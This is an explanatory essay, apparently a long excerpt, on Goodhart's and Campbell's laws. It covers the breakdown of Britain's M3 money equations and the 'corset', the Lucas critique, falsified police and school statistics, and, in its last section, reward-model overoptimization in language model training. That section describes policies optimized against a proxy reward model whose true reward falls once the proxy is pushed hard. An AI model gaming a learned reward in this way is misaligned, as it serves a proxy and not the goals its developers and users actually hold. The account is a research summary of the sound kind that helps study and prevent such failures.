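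Hacche then used the equations to forecast each of the next ten quarters, up to the first quarter of 1974. If the relationship had still held, only about one forecast in twenty should have missed by more than two standard errors. Eight of the ten M3 forecasts missed by more than that, all of them too low, compared with two of the ten for M1. The test was fairly lenient, because Hacche used the actual money stock from the previous quarter in each forecast, which kept errors from building up.

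The forecasts were worst for companies, whose holdings of M3 exceeded the forecast by more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973. Over the whole period, M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75%, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%.

### Banks that bid for deposits

Hacche's explanation was that broad money had become more attractive to hold. Once the cartel had gone, the clearing banks competed for large deposits in the money markets for the first time and began to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. These are receipts for a large deposit that the holder can sell before it matures. The value of certificates issued to private holders outside the banking system rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972.

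This account explains why M1 stayed much closer to its earlier pattern than M3 did. Companies held many of the deposits that the banks were bidding for, and M1 included none of them. Hacche also pointed to Canada, which had ended a similar cartel in 1967. Canadian banks then grew rapidly, and the money stock there moved away from its earlier pattern in much the same way.

At times companies could even profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Suppose a large company could borrow on its overdraft at 10% while banks were offering 11% for deposits. The company would make £10,000 a year by borrowing £1 million and depositing it. M3 would rise by £1 million, though nobody had earned or spent anything more. People at the time called this the merry-go-round, or round-tripping. A Treasury study found that bank lending in the first half of the 1973/74 financial year exceeded the forecast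 by £890 million, and attributed perhaps a third of the excess to round-tripping.

Hacche tested his explanation by adding the new interest rate to the equation. He first refitted the old M3 equation to data running to the end of 1972, which gave the absurd result that people's holdings would never settle. He then added a variable that was zero before the reform and followed the rate on three-month certificates afterwards. The equation became stable again, and the new rate had a significant positive effect. In forecasts for the five quarters from the start of 1973, the new equation made one significant error and the old one made three.

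This fixed only part of the problem. The new equation for companies still missed significantly in two of the five quarters, this time by forecasting too much. The estimated long-run effect of real income on M3 more than doubled, from 0.45% to about 1% for each 1% rise in income. If a missing interest rate had been the only problem, that estimate should have stayed about the same. Hacche chose among four versions of the new variable partly by how well they forecast, so the forecasts were not an independent check. He warned that the five quarters might reflect only the upheaval of the change.

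### Whether control caused the collapse

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse after it is put under pressure for control, so it matters when M3 became a target. The figures below come from Needham, except those for 1980/81, which come from *The long road to 1981*. From December 1976 the official measure was £M3, which left out deposits in foreign currencies.

| Period | Objective for growth | Published? | Actual growth |
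|---|---|---|---|
| 1971/72 | 3% a quarter | Yes, in the Budget speech | 15% over the year |
| 1972/73 | 20% | No | 27% |
| 1973/74 | Not more than 15% | No | 25% |
| 1976/77 | 12% | Yes, in July 1976 | 10% |
| 1977/78 | 9–13% | Yes | 16% |
| 1978/79 | 8–12% | Yes | 11% |
| 1980/81 | 7–11% | Yes | 19.1% |

Historians disagree about how seriously to take the early entries. *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* argues that the Bank and Treasury were following unpublished objectives from 1971, five years before the first published target. *The long road to 1981* describes officials who seemed to care little about any form of monetary control until 1974. By its account, even the 12% figure of July 1976 was a forecast or guideline that financial markets came to treat as a target.

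The 20% objective of March 1972 came from the Bank's equations, which officials used to calculate how much M3 would have to grow to accommodate the government's newly announced plan for 5% economic growth. But Hacche's equation had already made significant prediction errors for the last quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1972, before anyone could have responded to that objective. The relationship had broken down years before the government began publishing targets regularly. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, quotes a 1977 internal Bank note that found "no obvious simple, single equation" for M3. He describes the published targets as a way to restrain government spending and says they were not based on a stable equation.

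The authorities also put little pressure on M3 in the years when the equation failed. The reform depended on a willingness to raise interest rates, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, opposed raising them. The Canadian case also suggests that banking reform alone was enough to make the equation fail. Canada's equivalent change came in 1967, eight years before it began publishing monetary targets.

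One part of the episode does fit Goodhart's sentence closely. The Bank could order the clearing banks to lodge money with it in *special deposits*, which was meant to restrain the money supply by leaving them with less to lend. Instead, the banks bid for new deposits to replace that money. This raised deposit rates relative to lending rates, which made round-tripping more profitable and increased M3 further.

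For the rest, the answer depends on what counts as pressure. The Bank changed the rules partly to control money through interest rates, and the change broke the equation. But freeing the banks purely to increase competition, with no interest in the money supply, would probably have broken it too.

Goodhart wrote in his 1975 paper that monetarism rested largely on a stable demand for money, and that experience had "revealed weakness in this foundation" (quoted in Needham, *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, 2011). Goodhart's 2014 account of the episode doesn't mention his law. In it he still argued that much of the growth in M3 had been artificial and meant little for the real economy, though he accepted that monetary policy had made an unsustainable boom worse.

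### An equation that may have been wrong from the start

Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, argued that the Bank's equation was misspecified, meaning that it had the wrong form even for the years before the reform. They objected to how Hacche handled time. If they were right, the relationship that seemed to collapse may never have existed.

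Money, incomes and prices all tend to rise together over the years, which makes it easy to find relationships between them that mean nothing. Hacche therefore worked with changes from one quarter to the next instead of levels. He also applied a standard correction for *serial correlation*, which is the tendency of one quarter's error to resemble the last. A simple version with one explanatory variable, *x*, shows what such a correction assumes. Suppose that

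$$y_t=\beta x_t+v_t,\qquad v_t=\rho v_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where a share ρ of each quarter's error *v* carries over into the next and ε is new and random. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y_t=\rho y_{t-1}+\beta x_t-\rho\beta x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The last coefficient has to equal minus the product of the other two. Using only changes also sets ρ to 1. Economists can test these restrictions by letting all three coefficients take whatever values fit best. If the restrictions hold, the correction is the "convenient simplification" of the title. Hendry and Mizon argued that the restrictions did not hold for the Bank's data, and that a better equation would keep the levels.

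Levels matter because people respond to them. If a family that likes to keep two months' spending in the bank finds that it has three, it will probably run the balance down, even if its income and the interest rate do not change. An equation containing only changes has no term for the excess, so it cannot predict that the family will spend it.

If Hendry and Mizon were right, some of what the Bank took for a law of behaviour came from how its economists had fitted the equation. Goodhart's wording covers this case, since he wrote of any *observed* regularity. But pressure for control would then have had little to do with the failure, because a spurious relationship is liable to break down as soon as anything changes.

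Misspecification of this kind is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hacche estimated his M1 equation in the same way, with the same correction, and it kept forecasting tolerably well while his M3 equation failed. Also, as Goodhart pointed out in 2014, the cartel had kept the difference between the clearing banks' lending and deposit rates constant over the whole period that economists had studied. Even a better method could not have estimated from those data how people would respond if the difference changed. Hacche had listed a misspecified equation and a change in the structure of banking as separate explanations, but an important variable that had never changed before fits both.

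### The corset

The Bank's next attempt to control M3 is a much clearer case of evasion. In November 1973 Heath wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates, and the Bank asked Goodhart to find a way. Within days he replied with a memo comparing four methods of direct control. The one he preferred became the Supplementary Special Deposits scheme, known as the corset, which operated for most of the period from the end of 1973 to June 1980.

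The scheme penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. In Goodhart's proposal, a bank could increase these deposits by 1% a month, but it had to place 30% of any further increase with the Bank of England, which would pay no interest on it. If a bank went over its limit by £100 million and paid its depositors 10%, it would owe them £10 million a year but could lend only £70 million of the money, so it would have to charge 14.3% to cover the interest. At that rate, most banks would rather stop bidding for deposits.

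Goodhart predicted in the memo that borrowers and lenders would find ways around the scheme. Companies unable to borrow from a bank could borrow from one another, and banks could raise money through new kinds of paper that did not count as deposits, or through the market for dollars held outside the United States. He doubted that anybody really wanted to restrain the economy at that point. He wrote that the purpose was to present "more attractive looking monetary statistics, a cosmetic job", and suggested that the scheme's novelty might distract people from this purpose. In 2014 he called the memo deeply cynical and one of the highlights of his career.

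The evasion works because M3 counts deposits, but borrowers need credit. Suppose a company with spare cash would normally deposit £1 million, and its bank would lend the money to a builder. Under the corset, the bank can instead guarantee the builder's written promise to pay, and the company can buy that promise directly. The builder gets his £1 million, the company gets a safe asset that earns interest, and the bank takes a fee. M3 is £1 million lower than it would otherwise have been, but the builder can spend just as much.

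Lending could also move abroad after October 1979, when the new Conservative government abolished exchange controls, the rules that limited how much money could leave the country. A British company could now borrow from its bank through an office overseas, where the corset did not apply. Hotson recalls that the change destroyed the scheme almost overnight.

When the corset ended in June 1980, business that had gone elsewhere could return to the banks' balance sheets. £M3 grew by 19.1% over the 1980/81 target period, far above the target range of 7–11%. *The long road to 1981* lists the returning business as one cause, but not the largest. The government had borrowed much more than it planned, and companies short of cash during the recession were also borrowing heavily. The overshoot therefore exaggerates how much lending the corset had hidden. £M3 had also become hard to interpret, because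 its growth in 1980 included some credit that people had already been using.

This failure depended on people who gained by getting round the rule, so it resembles Campbell's corruption of an indicator more than it does the breakdown of 1971. The officials who wanted M3 to look better also used it to judge their own policy. Their actual objective was to lower inflation, and moving a loan from one balance sheet to another does not do that.

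### Three ways for a regularity to collapse

Goodhart's sentence does not give a reason for the collapse, and it covers at least three different ones. (Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of such failures has four parts and draws the lines elsewhere.)

The corset is an example of people adapting to the control itself. A statistic such as M3 summarizes millions of decisions that people made when the form of a loan mattered little to them. Once a rule makes one form expensive, they choose another, and they go to more trouble to do so when the restricted business is more valuable.

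In 1971 the surrounding structure changed. Companies moved their money into certificates of deposit to get a better interest rate, not to defeat a target, and most of them can't have known that there was one. The equations for M1 later failed in the same way. The Bank had proposed M1 as a second target in 1977, but the Treasury objected, so nobody had spent the decade trying to control it. The equations held until the early 1980s, when banks began paying interest on current accounts. According to Hotson, the economist who re-estimated them in 1982 concluded that they had become "useless for policy".

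Control can also erase a correlation when nobody adapts and the structure stays the same. Let *y* be something the authorities want to keep steady, such as spending in the economy. It depends on their instrument, *m*, and on outside disturbances, *u*:

$$y=m+u$$

Suppose first that *m* and *u* vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The variance of *y* is then 2, and the correlation between *m* and *y* is

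$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(m,y)}{\sigma_m\sigma_y}=\frac{1}{1\times\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

An economist who sees this correlation advises the authorities to use *m* to cancel out the disturbances. They do it well, with only a small error *e* that is independent of *u* and has a standard deviation of 0.1:

$$m=-u+e,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad y=e$$

The covariance of *m* and *y* is now only the variance of *e*, which is 0.01. The standard deviation of *m* is √1.01, or about 1.005, and that of *y* is 0.1. The correlation is therefore

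$$\frac{0.01}{1.005\times0.1}\approx0.10$$

The regularity has collapsed under control, as Goodhart predicted, but the policy has succeeded in reducing the standard deviation of *y* from 1.41 to 0.1. Raising *m* by one unit still raises *y* by one unit. An economist using only the new data would estimate the effect at about a hundredth of its real size, and might advise the authorities to stop using the only instrument that works.

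Central heating does the same thing in a house. The boiler burns far more gas in January than in April, while the living room stays at 20 degrees. Gas use and room temperature are then almost uncorrelated, even though the gas is heating the room, which would get colder without it.

Changing the instrument at random would distinguish this kind of collapse from the other two. If the authorities in the example deliberately raised the standard deviation of *e* to 1, the correlation would return to 0.71, because the connection was still there. If people had adapted or the structure had changed, the measured effect would differ from the old one. Engineers can run this test on a machine, but few governments would agree to disrupt their economies for it.

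The third explanation does not fit Britain in the early 1970s. It requires successful control, and M3 grew by 27% against an objective of 20%, during a boom that led to inflation of over 25%. But it shows why a correlation that disappears after a quantity becomes a target is not proof that anybody has gamed the target, or that the quantity no longer has any effect.

### The Lucas critique

A year after Goodhart's paper, the American economist Robert Lucas pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people decide what to do partly by forecasting what the government will do. If the government adopts a new policy rule, people change their forecasts and their behaviour, so the coefficients that economists estimated under the old rule no longer apply.

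Suppose a government occasionally sends out a surprise tax rebate of £100, and families spend £20 of it and save the rest. An economist might calculate that paying the rebate every year would raise spending by £20 per family. But families who expect £100 every year have a higher long-term income, and might spend £80 or £90 of the rebate. The £20 figure accurately described how families treat a surprise rebate, but they would no longer be surprised by an annual one.

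The Bank had made a related mistake in early 1971. Goodhart and Crockett had found that imposing ceilings on bank lending had no significant effect on M3. In a paper sent to the Treasury, the Bank inferred that removing the ceilings would also have little effect. Goodhart later noted that this might have been true if the cartel had stayed, but the Bank was abolishing the cartel and the ceilings together. This case involved a change in the rules of banking and had little to do with people's forecasts of policy.

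Lucas's argument is therefore narrower than Goodhart's sentence, although it explains more. It accounts for people adapting when they understand a new policy, but it does not cover the erased correlation, where the effect of *m* on *y* stays constant and only the statistics change. Lucas's remedy was to build models from people's preferences and the constraints they face, since these should survive a change of policy. In 1971 such a model would have shown the Bank that depositors like higher interest rates, but the Bank could not have used it to predict how many of them would move their money, because no data on that existed.

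Economists have tested the Lucas critique by looking for a date when the government's behaviour changed and checking whether the equation for the public's behaviour changed with it. If the equation did not change, the critique had no practical force in that case. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995) and found very little evidence that the problem had mattered in real data. Many economists had cited Lucas as a reason to distrust an equation, but few had shown that changed expectations had made one fail.

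In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé questioned how much such tests can reveal. He simulated an economy in which the critique was true by construction and applied a standard test to the resulting data. With samples of the length economists usually have, the test often failed to detect that the critique applied. A relationship can therefore pass the test and still break when policy next changes.

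## Campbell and the corruption of police, school and war statistics

Campbell wrote about people who care about a statistic because their pay, promotion or reputation depends on it. Probably few of the companies whose behaviour made the Bank of England's equations unreliable cared what happened to M3.

Campbell's two laws, one on the corruption of the indicator and the other on damage to the activity behind it, can each hold without the other. A head teacher who marks absent pupils as present corrupts the attendance figures, but the pupils who attend learn as much as before. A school that drops music to make time for arithmetic practice changes what its pupils learn, even if no arithmetic score is falsified. The difference matters for overoptimization because damage to the activity lowers the true objective directly, whereas a false number can leave it unchanged, at least until somebody acts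 on that number.

### Police, contractors, factories and battalions

Campbell's evidence was largely anecdotal. His first long example was the *clearance rate*, the share of crimes that the police solve, which some American authorities used to judge their police departments. Suppose a department records 100 burglaries and solves 30. If officers don't record 25 of the unsolved ones, the rate rises from 30% to 40%, though the police have solved no more burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had described officers who failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, because only the police kept a record of the complaints.

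Skolnick also described a bargain in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The more he confessed to, the lighter the sentence. In the example above, twenty confessions would raise the clearance rate from 30% to 50%. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. If so, the courts were rewarding burglars for lying, and the police had presumably stopped looking for the real culprits.

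In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous, but the contractors had read their contract correctly, and the fault lay partly with whoever had made a proxy for learning the contract's objective. Campbell also passed on rumours of subtler tricks in similar programmes, such as teaching only the children with the lowest scores on the first test. Some of them had scored low because they had a bad day, so their scores would rise next time even without teaching.

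Soviet factories show that a target can damage the activity it measures even when nobody falsifies the reports. According to Campbell, the value, weight and number of a factory's products had all been useful summaries of its output before they became official targets. A nail factory with a target for weight would make only its largest nails, and one with a target for numbers would make only its smallest. Either factory could report its output accurately and still leave builders short of the nails they needed.

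Officials introduced the "body count" in Vietnam because American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties had been impossible to verify and unbelievably high. The new measure covered only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. The army then used the count to judge battalions, and senior officers pressed field commanders to score well. Having bodies to count became a goal in itself, sometimes in place of gaining territory. Because guerrillas could be of either sex and almost any age, it was also easy to count a dead villager as an enemy. Campbell blamed the count for the massacre at My Lai, and wrote that Lieutenant Calley had been getting bodies for the weekly report. That explanation is too simple, because other units worked under the same count without massacring a village, but the count may well have made such killings easier to pass off as success.

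### Chicago's votes and its census

None of these stories proves that using a number for decisions corrupts it, since the numbers might have been bad anyway. Campbell addressed this problem by comparing Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Officials took elaborate precautions to protect the voting and very few to protect the census. Yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, although it missed many young black men. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had made political use of the census. For decades politicians had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census.

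If poor measurement were the cause, the census should have been the more corrupt of the two, since it had a known error and weaker safeguards. But this is only one comparison, in a city with an unusually strong party machine. A study that followed a single number while its use changed would be more convincing.

Using a statistic to make decisions is also not enough to corrupt it. Campbell listed the cost-of-living index among the statistics that already influenced government decisions, but he said it seemed relatively immune to distortion. A trade union whose members' wages follow the index would gain from a rise, but it can't do much about the price of bread. The statisticians who collect the prices could change the figure but would gain nothing from it.

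Campbell's cases suggest three conditions for corruption, although he did not list them himself. People have to know that somebody is using the number, they have to gain when it moves, and they need a way to move it that is easier than improving what it measures.

Suppose a teacher can earn a bonus for each point her class gains on a test. Extra lessons would cost her $80 a point in time and effort. Changing the pupils' answers would cost $5 a point, plus a 1% risk per point of losing $5,000, for an expected cost of $55 a point. At a bonus of $50 a point she does neither, and at $60 she cheats. At $100 the lessons would also be worth giving, but cheating is still cheaper. If better supervision raises the risk to 3%, cheating costs $155 a point, and at a $100 bonus she gives the lessons instead. Most people also dislike cheating, which adds to its cost. In this example, raising the stakes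 produces cheating before it produces any extra teaching, roughly as Campbell's "the more … the more" would suggest.

### A familiar test and an unfamiliar one

In the late 1980s almost every American state was reporting test scores above the national average. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) suspected that many of the gains in scores were specific to the tests that schools had prepared for. They studied third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, in a large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district had used a commercial multiple-choice test, labelled Test C in the study. It then changed to a similar one, Test B, and published the results school by school. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

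The district reported scores as *grade equivalents*. A score of 3.7 is typical of pupils in the seventh month of third grade, about when the district held its tests. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced Test C, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990. On Test C, however, the median school scored only 3.8 in 1990, or 3.7 by more recent national norms, about six months behind its Test B result. From the Test B scores alone, parents could reasonably have concluded that the schools had recovered.

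Individual pupils showed the same gap. Among roughly 750 who took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile in mathematics on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In vocabulary, the figures were 48th and 35th.

To check whether the pupils had simply not tried on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave another sample a parallel version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. This version didn't count either, yet the results were within one month or two percentile points of the official scores. The similarity also suggests that teachers had not just drilled the exact questions, although practice on the first version may have hidden some of the effect of drilling. The pupils' learning seems to have carried over to new questions of the same type, but much less well to a different test.

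The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. These were harder, so the researchers adjusted the scores using pupils from two other districts. In one of those districts, little depended on the results. Even after this adjustment, pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on Test B.

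The reading results were less consistent. The median pupil had the same grade equivalent on both commercial tests and only a slightly lower percentile rank on Test C. Reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been false.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the claim that high stakes inflate scores, points out that the study identifies neither the district nor the tests. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check the result. The researchers had promised confidentiality because many districts thought the study too risky politically, and one of their main sites withdrew weeks before testing. Neither commercial test measures achievement perfectly, and Test B may have matched the district's ordinary lessons better than Test C did, for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

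The study is good evidence that an indicator can lose its value, but weaker evidence that teaching got worse. Mathematics scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but the 1986 pupils had presumably practised for it, so the fall may only mean that schools had stopped preparing for that test. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites early studies showing that teaching suffered where tests covered only simple skills, because teachers spent no time on harder ones.

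### Teachers who changed the answers

Chicago's schools later came closer to providing the test that the votes and the census could not, because the city changed how it used an indicator without changing the indicator itself. Until 1996, schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to show parents and teachers how a child was getting on. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. A school that failed to improve could be closed, and its staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up.

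Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in the records of these tests from 1993 to 2000. They had each pupil's answer to every question, for more than 40,000 classroom-years. One sign of cheating is a large gain that disappears, because pupils whose teacher has corrected their answers know no more the following year. For each class they calculated

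$$\text{SCORE}=g_t^2+(1-g_{t+1})^2$$

where *g* is the percentile rank of the pupils' average gain, from 0 to 1, this year and then next year. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If an excellent teacher takes a class to 0.95 and it makes an average gain the next year, it scores only 1.15.

The other sign is an unusual pattern in the answers. A teacher in a hurry will correct many pupils' answers to the same run of questions, which leaves an unlikely block of identical answers. Pupils may also get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of this kind to rank classes by how suspicious their answers were.

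Suspicious answers and unusual swings in score can each occur without cheating, and in most classes the two were only weakly related. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with unusual swings rose steeply. The researchers treated the excess as cheating. Their estimates ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cutoff they used, and they put the minimum at 4–5%.

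They then tested the method on data they had altered themselves. When they simulated moderate cheating by correcting six answers for half of a class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases. When they simulated a good teacher who had produced the same gain honestly, it wrongly flagged only 2%.

The best evidence came in spring 2002, when the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the official test. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's units. Citywide, the average gain on the official test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

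| Classes, as sorted before the retest | Reading: official test | Reading: retest | Mathematics: official test | Mathematics: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes with suspicious answers lost much of their gain within weeks. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept almost all of theirs, so their pupils really had learned more.

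Cheating also responded to incentives. The two reforms raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points in classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes equally far above average, which had little to fear from the reforms, showed no significant change. The average effect across all classes was too small to distinguish from chance.

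Differences between classrooms fit the conditions about gain and difficulty. Cheating was more common where more of the pupils' scores counted in the official results. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would need two sets of answers to cheat. Nobody assigned these arrangements at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways. But all of these patterns would be odd if Jacob and Levitt were detecting something other than cheating.

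### Washington's crime figures

The most thoroughly investigated recent case is that of the police in Washington, D.C. Officials reviewed the records but did not run a controlled test of Campbell's law. In August 2025 President Trump declared a "crime emergency" in the city and accused it of publishing false crime numbers. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee later concluded that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had "pressured and at times directed commanders to manipulate crime data", a finding it repeated in its *Letter to MPD Requesting Document* (2026). Smith denied wrongdoing. House Democrats replied that commanders had uniformly testified to a real and significant fall in crime since 2023, according to Lybrand's *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe* (2026).

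The alleged methods closely resemble the downgrading of offences that Campbell described half a century earlier, when he wrote that President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly corrupted the crime figures. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) gives the example of thefts that officers relabelled as "taking property without a right", a misdemeanour. Townhall, a conservative website, quotes a commander who told the committee that officers had recorded burglaries as unlawful entry plus theft, a combination the public report leaves out.

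The city's inspector general reviewed the records for 2015 to 2025 and published his findings in July 2026. AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) reports that he found a prolonged failure of supervision but did not indicate fraud or intent. He linked the errors to the 2013 closure of an independent unit that had reviewed crime reports. Neither the House inquiry nor a separate one by the U.S. attorney's office led to criminal charges, although 13 officers went on leave after an internal investigation.

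The direction of the errors can help distinguish carelessness from pressure, since careless officers should sometimes make a crime look worse than it was. The U.S. attorney's office found a significant number of reports whose misclassification made crime appear lower. That points to pressure, but the office belongs to the administration that had made the accusation, and both sides had something to gain from the numbers.

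Homicides are much harder to reclassify. SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* gives 274 homicides for 2023, 187 for 2024 and 128 for 2025. The fall of about a third between 2023 and 2024 came before the federal intervention. Violent crime therefore probably declined while officers were misclassifying other offences. A corrupt indicator can still move in the right direction, although the homicide figures don't show how far burglary fell.

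### How to protect an indicator

Campbell wanted institutions to make permanent use of outside evaluators, like the one who caught the Texarkana contractors. In a later experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as watchdog. Washington, D.C., had such a check and lost it, but emergency calls could now provide another because they leave a record that the police do not write themselves, which was missing in Skolnick's day. The inspector general proposed comparing these calls with police reports to find incidents that officers had left out. The Washington Informer reports that the department declined and that he urged it to reconsider.

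Outside supervision makes cheating harder, and Jacob and Levitt thought it could, at fairly low cost, greatly reduce the kind they had found. It would not stop every tactic for raising scores, and they cite other researchers who found schools feeding pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during the tests.

Campbell also proposed removing the motive to corrupt the statistics. He argued that evaluators should judge programmes and refuse to judge individual teachers, officials or welfare recipients, who can sabotage a study that threatens them. He confessed that he recommended this partly out of "cowardice". It would probably work, but many governments want to use indicators to hold particular people to account, and his proposal rules that out.

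Campbell also wanted researchers to study indicators that resist distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. Homicide statistics resist distortion for a different reason. It is hard to hide a murder or call it something else.

Campbell was least sure of the remedy of using several imperfect indicators at once, and V. F. Ridgway had doubted in 1956 that it would help. Campbell did not give Ridgway's reasons, but one of Campbell's own examples suggests why the doubt is sensible. Employment office staff rushed interviews when they were judged by how many cases they handled, and concentrated on the people who needed the least help when they were judged by how many they placed in jobs. Staff who had to meet both targets could hold quick interviews with the easiest cases.

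A second indicator is more useful as a check than as another target. Teachers no longer had a reason to prepare for Test C, so it could expose the problem with Test B. If the district had rewarded scores on both tests, teachers would have prepared for both.

Manheim suggests ways round this, including keeping a measure secret, choosing it at random, or deciding on it only after the work is finished. If a district drew one of four tests by lot each spring, preparing for the quirks of any one test would help only a quarter of the time. However, people tend to distrust a system that judges them by secret rules. Manheim also recommends imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it.

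Targets can do good, and in schools they sometimes seem to. Jacob and Levitt cite several earlier studies suggesting that holding schools accountable for test scores may raise achievement. Their own retest shows that large gains can be real, but not that the reforms caused them. In the example of the teacher and her bonus, a target improves teaching once teaching is the easiest way to raise the score, so the target's effect depends greatly on how hard it is to raise the score in other ways.

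## Training a language model against a learned reward

Koretz and his colleagues had one chance to compare a school district's published scores with the results of a second test. Engineers who train a language model can check the learned reward in a similar way at every stage of training, if they use a program in place of the human judges.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment of this kind at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The experiment needed so many comparisons of answers that using people would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They defined its score as the true objective and called it the *gold* reward.

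The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept back 10% of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded how the gold reward changed.

One of the questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score nearly four times as high as the sponge's but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Single questions give erratic results like these, and the smooth curves appear only in averages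 over many questions. Because the gold model rated the pothole above the correct answer, the example also shows that the gold reward is a true objective only by definition.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy stays as it is, but it produces *n* answers and the engineers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means harder optimization. The KL divergence between the answers they keep and the policy's ordinary answers is

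$$D_{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, step by step. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these two curves fitted the average gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods, and the starting policy has a reward of zero. In the first curve, *a* sets how steeply the gold reward rises and *b* how soon it turns down. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, it gives:

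| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled (*n*) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Somebody who sampled 24 million answers and kept the proxy's favourite would do no better on average than somebody who took the first answer.

The real data do not go that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats, and the formula held. Few claims about Goodhart's law have passed a test set in advance. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support because Gao and colleagues ran no such test of it. They also thought it probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

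Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and its gold reward declines more slowly after the peak. The gold reward returns to zero at twice the peak's distance on the best-of-*n* curve, and at *e* (about 2.7) times the peak's distance on the reinforcement learning curve. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for example, reinforcement learning reaches its peak of 1.36 at about 7 nats and returns to zero at about 55. Distances in nats therefore can't be compared directly between the two methods. Plots of gold reward against proxy score looked much more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

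### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were better proxies. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold *a* constant across reward model sizes, while *b* fell as size increased. A small change in *b* has a large effect. If *a* is 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

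In a comparison of only two policies, size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as wide for both.

### Current reward models

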